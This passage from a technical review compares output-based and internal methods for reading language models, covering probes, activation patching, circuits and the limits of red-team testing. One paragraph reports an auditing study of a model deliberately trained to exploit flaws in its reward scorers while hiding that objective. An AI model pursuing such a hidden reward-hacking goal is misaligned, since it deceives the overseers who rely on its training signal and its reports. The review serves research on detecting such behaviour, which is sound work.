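| Accuracy of written answers | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
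| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its margins avoided this problem. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.008, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts just above zero.

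Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, since a probe can add at most 0.020 to a margin's AUC of 0.980. The probe closed about two thirds of the gap between the margin's AUC and a perfect score in the smallest model, and about two fifths in the largest. It also correctly classified 52 of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

Adjusting the threshold can't fix every failure. When the prompt told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the output still contained the information, but a user would have to know that the labels were swapped.

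All the problems were synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The results don't show whether the gap is equally small in today's largest models or on questions with less clear-cut answers.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | Remedy |
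|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

Another test of the diagnosis used a maze task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to verify its final position. Each false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate whether the answer was YES or NO. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both little better than chance (0.5). For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage was larger here than on the logic problems, though both measurements were much less accurate.

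"Absent" means only that a linear probe found little, and a more flexible one might find more. Information classed as "concealed" might still show in the model's other logits, because the margin uses only two.

### Two logits or all of them

If the unembedding matrix has full rank, the logits together contain as much information as the last hidden state, and a linear probe on all of them can match any linear probe on that state. An internal measurement then adds information only if it uses earlier layers or earlier positions in the text. A probe on the hidden state may still be easier to train, because it has a few thousand inputs rather than a hundred thousand.

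In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how many logits are needed in practice, using three models that handle both images and text. They asked each model whether a picture of simple shapes contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. They trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from either the best layer of hidden states or different numbers of logits for the first word of the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

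| Input to the probe | Object's colour, accuracy | Object's size, accuracy | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| About 70 to 80 logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 500 to 600 logits, with only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| YES and NO only | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
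| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A probe can recover the object's colour from about 70 logits as well as it can from the hidden states, although a comparison using only the YES and NO logits would suggest that the colour is hidden inside the model. For the number of other objects, however, hidden states still give the best estimate, even when the probe has several hundred logits. Commercial interfaces commonly show only 20 logits, which removes much of the information but not all of it.

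These results also suggest a stronger baseline for the logic experiment, where Villuri and colleagues compared a trained probe with an untrained difference between two logits. A classifier trained on a few hundred logits might have closed some of the 0.076 gap, or shown that only earlier layers contain the missing information.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests the reverse, how much output probabilities add to an internal measurement. It reports that adding a sentence's average log-probability per token to a grammar probe on hidden states hardly improved the probe. The log-probability was largely redundant because the hidden states already predicted it fairly well. But a sentence's probability also depends on how common its message is, as Hu and colleagues showed, so it is a weak output baseline for judging the grammaticality of unrelated sentences.

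### Facts that a model almost never writes

The best-known evidence for a large gap comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them. If the samples didn't include the dataset's correct answer, it was added.

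They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. For a scoring method $S$, the measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer $a$ scores higher than the incorrect answer $\tilde a$:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs for the question $q$. Two of the output scores were the probability of the answer's tokens and that probability adjusted for length. A third, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the token "True" when the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

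One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
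| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe did better than all three output scores for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage over the best of them was 40 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, largely because P(True) worked well on Llama. In about 7 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model produced no correct answers in 1,000 attempts.

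A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates, and a model that is equally biased towards "True" for every candidate leaves that order unchanged. This gap is therefore better evidence for internal access than the case of a model that always answers YES.

The output baseline could have been stronger. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible output score, but they compared a probe trained on 2,000 questions with marked answers to three output scores that needed no training. A classifier trained on many logits after the "is this correct?" prompt would be a fairer comparison. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" also counts as a failure for P(True), although the logit margin might have separated them.

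The correct training examples exactly matched the name in the dataset, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. A probe might therefore also have learned, in part, to recognise how a database writes names, which would help it pick out the correct answers that the researchers added by hand. A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much this matters.

The probe's benefit was modest for choosing among answers that the model does produce. Greedy decoding was right 21.2 per cent of the time. Picking the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3 per cent, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7 per cent. The table of these results omits P(True), the best of the output scores.

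### Detecting errors

An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a probe can detect a model's errors in ordinary written answers, using four models and ten datasets. The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the hidden states at "Hartford" contained more information about whether the answer was correct than those at the end of the sentence. The table compares the best of the study's six main output scores with two probes, one at the last token of the question and one at the answer itself. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

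| Model and dataset | Best output score, AUC | Probe at end of question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer was always the best, but its advantage ranged from 0.04 to 0.33. Output scores also improved when they were taken from the answer's tokens. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest logit among those tokens had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the lowest logit in the whole reply. It was even more accurate than a probe on the reply's last token, which had an AUC of 0.71.

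On Winobias, the probe at the end of the question did much better than any output score. The model had not yet written anything, so the probe must have been predicting which questions the model tends to get wrong. Such predictions are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the model had the right answer internally. The rise from 0.82 to 0.92 at the answer token suggests that the hidden states also contained information about the particular answer.

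The advantage mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Such probes rarely did better than the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, and the exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. A probe trained on general-knowledge errors would therefore be a poor choice for detecting errors in unrelated tasks, because the lowest logit does about as well and needs no training.

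Even on the task a probe was trained for, the visible text may be as informative as the probe. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten features of the text, including its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. When the answers were marked carefully, it beat the probes on the 4-billion-parameter model by 12 to 13 points. Many wrong answers were fragments, so a reader could have spotted them without measuring the model's internals.

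### Unfamiliar inputs

An error detector is most useful on inputs unlike those its designers tested. A probe may fail on such inputs because it relies on features that merely accompanied correct answers in training. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by using only hidden states that earlier experiments had shown to influence the answer.

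One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers first use familiar questions to find the part of the hidden state that carries a key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For a new question, such as one with lira signs instead of dollar signs, they copy that part of its hidden state into the model's runs on familiar questions. If the altered runs tend to give the same answer that the model gave to the new question, the copied part probably produced that answer, and the method predicts that the answer is correct.

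On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as output confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, this method raised the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Those earlier methods included ordinary probes as well as output confidence, so the figure combines the gain over probes with the gain over output confidence.

Huang and colleagues strengthened the output baseline by fitting a temperature, but this doesn't correct a bias towards YES. Suppose a model has a bias of 3 towards YES, and its margins on three questions are −1, 1 and 7, so it answers NO, YES and YES. Its confidence depends on the distance from zero, so the first two answers look equally doubtful, and dividing every margin by a temperature leaves them tied. Subtracting the bias gives −4, −2 and 4, so the NO is well supported and the first YES falls on the NO side. This recentred margin would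 be a stronger baseline on yes/no questions. But the bias can change with the wording, which would make recentring less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so the causal method might still do better there.

Besides access to hidden states, the method requires already knowing how the model solves the task, which researchers have worked out for only a few tasks.

An early result favours confidence signals over a simple probe. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In a pilot with one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right up to 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on confidence signals up to 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error are large, at 7.5 and 10 points.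 The probe also used the hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model began to reason, while the confidence signals came from the reasoning itself, so the classifier may have done better because it had later information. The proposal calls the confidence signals "model-internal", so they may not all be available from the output.

### Audits with different access

Predicting errors on a known task is easier than finding a problem that nobody has described. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team did not discover it, and could only send the model prompts and read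 the replies.

The result is weak evidence that internal access in particular helped, though it is often taken as support for that. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams also had the training data, and their methods included searching that data and attacking the model with unusual prompts, as well as analysing its hidden states. To isolate the value of hidden states, a comparison would need to give every team the same training data, or none, and include several teams that could see all the logits but nothing earlier in the network.

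## How far do internal methods rely on the output distribution?

Researchers with full access to a model can change its hidden states as well as read them, and changing them is the usual way to show that a component causes a behaviour. They nearly always measure the output to find out whether a change had an effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) therefore think it misleading to contrast mechanistic methods with behavioural ones. Experiments on a model's internals produce evidence that no prompt could, but their results depend on which feature of the output the researchers choose to measure.

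### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others.

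They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. Both measures ignore every other token. The correct name had an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model on the task, 79.7 per cent, presumably because it requires the correct name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

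To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called path patching:

1. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above and recorded the logit difference.
2. They ran it on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and saved the output of one head.
3. They ran the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, but only along the path from that head to the logits that passes through no other head.
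4. They compared the new logit difference with the original one.

The replacement sentence repeats no name, so the output saved from it contains nothing that would identify Mary as the answer. If replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference, the head was contributing to the correct answer. Replacing three heads in the later layers caused large falls. These heads mostly attended to the correct name and copied it, so the researchers called them name movers. Replacing two other heads, labelled 10.7 and 11.10 after their layer and position, raised the logit difference, so they normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

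Wang and colleagues then traced the paths backwards. They found heads that detect the repeated name and others that turn the name movers' attention away from it. In their explanation, the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and writes the remaining one.

The finished circuit has 26 heads. It was scored by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over the three-name sentences. This changed the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's score.

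Some of the evidence in "Interpretability in the Wild" came directly from the model's internals. For example, the name mover heads gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average, which can be measured without looking at the output. But attention alone doesn't show that a head affects anything, so the paper used the logit difference to measure heads' effects. Even its test of whether a head's weights copy names multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens.

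An explanation can also score well despite having gaps. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. Judged by that test alone, the name movers would have seemed unimportant. A smaller circuit that left out these backup heads and the two heads that lower the correct answer's logit matched the full model about as well as the 26-head circuit did.

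They therefore added a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still agree. Random removals produced only small disagreements. A search for bad cases found a set of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit reproduces the model's preference on ordinary sentences, but it does not fully account for what the model can do when some of its heads are removed.

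### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tests how much such findings depend on the method. Its experiments patch in the opposite direction. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run with one state replaced by its counterpart from the clean run, and measures how far this brings back the answer "Paris". Researchers commonly score the result in one of three ways.

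| Measure | Effect of restoring one state |
|---|---|
| Probability | $P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$ |
| Logit difference | $\dfrac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$, where $LD$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" |
| KL divergence | $D(P_{\text{clean}} \Vert P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \Vert P_{\text{patched}})$ |

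For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the normalised effect is 4/8, or 0.5.

In the indirect-object task, measuring effects by probability missed head 11.10, which both the logit difference and KL divergence identified as important. Corrupting each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary" made "John" the right answer and left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that probability by more than 0.03. A head counted as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022.

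The problem comes from the softmax formula. Suppose one head raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. From a starting probability of 0.03, the first change takes it to 0.186 and the second to 0.004. The increase in probability is six times the decrease, though the logit changes are equal in size. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences more heavily, by using three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and measuring the change in probability detected neither of the heads that lower the correct answer's logit.

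The choice of measure also affects how strongly patching seems to support the well-known hypothesis that a model recalls a fact while processing the last token of its subject. In GPT-2 XL, the total effect of patching at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, the increase cancels out, so the head isn't mistaken for part of the mechanism that chooses between Mary and John. This makes the metric sensible for studying why the model prefers Mary to John. But that head also helps explain why the model writes a name at all, and the logit difference would miss it. KL divergence would detect its effect, along with changes unrelated to names.

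The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the subject's vectors instead of substituting another subject. For factual recall, noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high as substitution did. Noise can also disturb the mechanism under study. On normal sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The choice of which words to change matters too. Changing only the second mention of the subject revealed at most one of the three name movers, whereas almost every method found all three when the earlier names were changed.

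### Scoring circuits in MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for mechanisms, tried to make results comparable by fixing some of these choices. *MIB* supplies the same prompts and replacement prompts to everyone and scores a circuit $C$ from a network $N$ by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the whole network.

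A circuit can score more than 1 by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer. If $m$ is 3.5 for the whole network, 0.5 for the disabled one and 4.1 for the circuit, then $f$ is 3.6/3.0, or 1.2. A score above 1 is good if the aim is to find the parts that help the model, but bad if it is to describe everything the model does. *MIB* therefore reports both the average of $f$, which the extra 0.2 improves, and the average distance between $f$ and 1, which it worsens. Both averages cover ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method can't score well just because one size suits it.

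Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of $m$ is perfect and that the measure partly defines the task. As an independent check, they trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They could then compare the connections a method selected with those in that circuit. Researchers can rarely score a claim about internals without using outputs, and it was possible here only because they had built the circuit into the model.

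The benchmark can still expose weak methods. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states into many candidate features, did no better than the model's individual neurons at locating concepts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some entrants in a later competition based on *MIB* did substantially better at this by using non-linear methods. The judges scored them by altering the concept in the hidden state and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

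### The logit lens

Another method uses the output vocabulary to describe the middle of the network. The logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post, takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the last one:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The method gives a distribution over tokens at every layer. A researcher might see "Rome" ranked first at layer 10 and "Paris" ranked first at layer 20, and infer that the model changed its prediction between those layers. Unlike a probe, the method requires no training or labels.

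The inference depends on middle layers representing tokens in the same way as the last one. In the four-token model from earlier, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the unembedding matrix, a last hidden state of (1, −0.5) makes token 4 the most probable. If a middle layer contains the same two numbers in the opposite order, (−0.5, 1), then, ignoring normalisation, the lens puts token 2 first and token 4 last. The ranking is wrong even though the middle layer contains all the information, because the unembedding matrix fits the order used in the last layer.

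*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo model, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer's output before the unembedding matrix, and its distributions tend to move smoothly towards the final output.

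The correction creates a new problem, because a trained translation may extract information that the later layers never use. Both lenses compute a distribution that the model itself never outputs at the middle layer. If "Paris" appears at layer 20, the later layers might build on it, overwrite it or ignore it, and the researcher has to intervene on the model to find out which. A lens also reveals little about information that has no obvious token, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence.

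### Information that a model doesn't use

Probes do not use the output vocabulary, but they have a similar limitation. The Bau Lab notes in its teaching material that a probe's results may not reflect how the model performs the task it was trained for. In an extreme case, the inert component described earlier can record whether a text is in English without affecting any output. Barez and colleagues therefore urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

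How far internal methods rely on outputs matters for claims that models have beliefs. The draft paper *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses four conditions that other philosophers have proposed for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate most of the time, cohere with other such states, and occur across different topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. A probe that separates true statements from false ones can provide evidence for at most the first three. It may also have learned something other than truth that often accompanies it, such as what experts widely believe. One early truth probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

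To show that a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change the internal state that carries it and look for a change in the output. A clear change is good evidence, but the absence of one is ambiguous. GPT-2 Small uses its name mover heads on ordinary sentences, yet disabling them barely affected the logit difference because other heads compensated. The information might also matter only in a different context. For example, whether a text is in English may not affect the next word, but may determine the answer when a user asks what language the text is in.

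### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect result from an intervention may leave the mechanism undetermined. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 subsets of connections, few enough for a computer to check. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, which is too many to check.

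There is more than one way to compute XOR:

| Inputs A, B | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two procedures can compute whether exactly one of A and B is true. The first computes "at least one" and "both", and outputs 1 if "at least one" is true and "both" is false. The second computes "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 if either is true. They always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ.

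A common strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then work out what the circuit's parts compute. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits within the XOR network that reproduced its outputs without error, and several consistent interpretations of each. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, a researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will say that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, but with a threshold of 1.5 it detects whether both are.

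The other strategy starts with a procedure and searches the network for its intermediate values. Suppose a network computes XOR, and certain neurons are thought to encode "both inputs are 1". The experimenter runs the network on (1, 0), but copies in those neurons' activations from a run on (1, 1). In the proposed procedure, that swap changes the answer from 1 to 0, so the network's answer should change too. The score is the share of swaps in which the procedure and the network give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate procedures for XOR, and both scored perfectly in the same network, each at several different sets of neurons.

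These are stricter tests than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, and they still didn't single out one explanation. It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of runs to swap between. An experiment on a language model can use thousands of prompts, so a wrong explanation has many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more parts in which a wrong explanation could happen to fit, and the non-linear methods that did well in the *MIB* competition search among more possible fits than linear ones do.

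Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. This is a good reason to tolerate explanations at different levels, but it doesn't apply to the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts a model's behaviour or helps to control it, or could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

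### Behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede go further, arguing from problems with internal evidence that researchers who want to know whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions should begin with its behaviour in varied contexts. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account implies that what she accepts can change with the practical stakes, whereas what she believes should depend on the evidence. An internal state that tracks the statement "he is innocent" could be either belief or acceptance. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes the model's behaviour.

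The argument comes from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), in which Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues wrote that better tools for manipulating neurons had encouraged too much confidence in explaining behaviour from the brain's parts alone. They doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. In their more detailed example, researchers had applied signals across the whole body of fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. The researchers realised only after observing how the fish catch prey that such signals mainly resemble communication from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

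*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* concludes that behavioural work provides understanding, that neural interventions test causality, and that the behavioural work should usually come first. Krakauer told the podcast host Jim Rutt that by behaviour he means, ideally, ecologically valid actions in pursuit of a goal. The probability of "Mary" after a template sentence is very different from such actions. His argument therefore supports testing models in realistic and varied situations, and does not give next-token probabilities special status.

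Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training and system instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They cite an experiment in which models stated an opinion and chose an action, such as picking single-use or reusable utensils, before and after reading about or debating the subject. Both the opinions and the choices shifted, and the researchers could establish this without examining hidden states or deciding whether the models believed anything.

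The feather comparison is a little unfair to the study of circuits, because that work normally begins with a behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the indirect-object task before they looked for any attention heads. The complaint about narrow contexts is fairer, since their 15 templates are a small sample of the ways people write about giving. Friedman and Duede also accept that their own proposal has limits, since behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They expect internal methods to remain useful, though as the smaller part of the work.

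### Rival procedures with the same outputs

The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that some questions about mechanism cannot be answered from behaviour. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities after every possible text, but one makes verbs agree by carrying the subject's number forward and the other by looking back for the subject. Varying the context cannot show which network uses which method.

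An intervention can test whether a network carries the subject's number through the words "to the" or retrieves it directly from "key". The experimenter runs each network on "The key to the cabinets" but replaces the hidden states at "to the" with those from "The keys to the cabinets". If the number information travels through those words, the logit margin between "is" and "are" should move towards "are". If the network retrieves it directly from "key", the margin should stay about the same.

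The experimenter still reads the result from the output, but it is the output of an altered network. Prompts reveal only $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of token $y$ after text $x$. Interventions reveal

$$P\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(h = v)\big)$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets hidden state $h$ to the value $v$. Two networks can agree on every value of the former and differ on the latter. So the fact that researchers score interventions by outputs doesn't reduce internal evidence to behavioural evidence.

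This reply works for questions about which procedure a network follows, although the XOR experiments show that interventions may leave several candidates. It works less well against Friedman and Duede's main examples. Belief and acceptance respond differently to evidence and stakes, so the difference between them should appear somewhere in behaviour. Many proposed mechanisms also predict different outputs for some input, and then a well-chosen prompt is enough to distinguish them. For example, a rule based on the nearest noun predicts the wrong verb in some sentences.

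The indirect-object study used both kinds of evidence. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should make it answer wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
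| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction could have failed, and the control with the wrong name rules out the extra sentence as the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also found that the heads that normally respond to the repeated subject attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation didn't cover.

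## What can a finite set of behavioural tests not establish?

A well-chosen prompt can refute a claim about a model, but a model that passes every test may still fail later. The failure may be too rare to appear in the tests, or it may occur only under conditions the tests didn't include. Larger samples and more precise measurements help detect rare failures, but they do much less to reveal those that depend on untested conditions.

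### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models.

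If a model produces no harmful answers in 10,000 trials, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.0003. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.0003 means 300 failures a day, though the true number could also be zero. Lowering this upper estimate to one failure a day would take about three million trials with no harmful answers.

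The trials also have to be independent, and repeated samples from the same prompt are independent evidence only about that prompt. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 prompts 100 times each, and some prompts always cause a failure while the rest never do. If none of the 10,000 samples fails, they count as only 100 trials, so up to 3 per cent of similar prompts could still cause failures, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a million uses a day.

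A model that fails on a prompt one time in 20 will pass 95 per cent of tests that sample the prompt only once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures from every model tested, with a rate of about 5.5 per cent even at temperature 0.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the evaluator detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If an automatic scorer misses half the harmful answers, the upper limit doubles to about $6/n$.

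### How much should a clean result change a belief?

The rule of three gives the rates that a clean result leaves open, but not how strongly the result favours a low rate over a higher one. Kaur compares how probable the clean result would be at two possible rates, $p_u$ for an unsafe model and $p_s$ for a safer one:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two models' harm rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, $\Lambda$ is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as probable from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, and a clean result is only about 1.3 times as probable from the safer model. With 100,000 prompts, if the suspected harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result less than doubles the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate.

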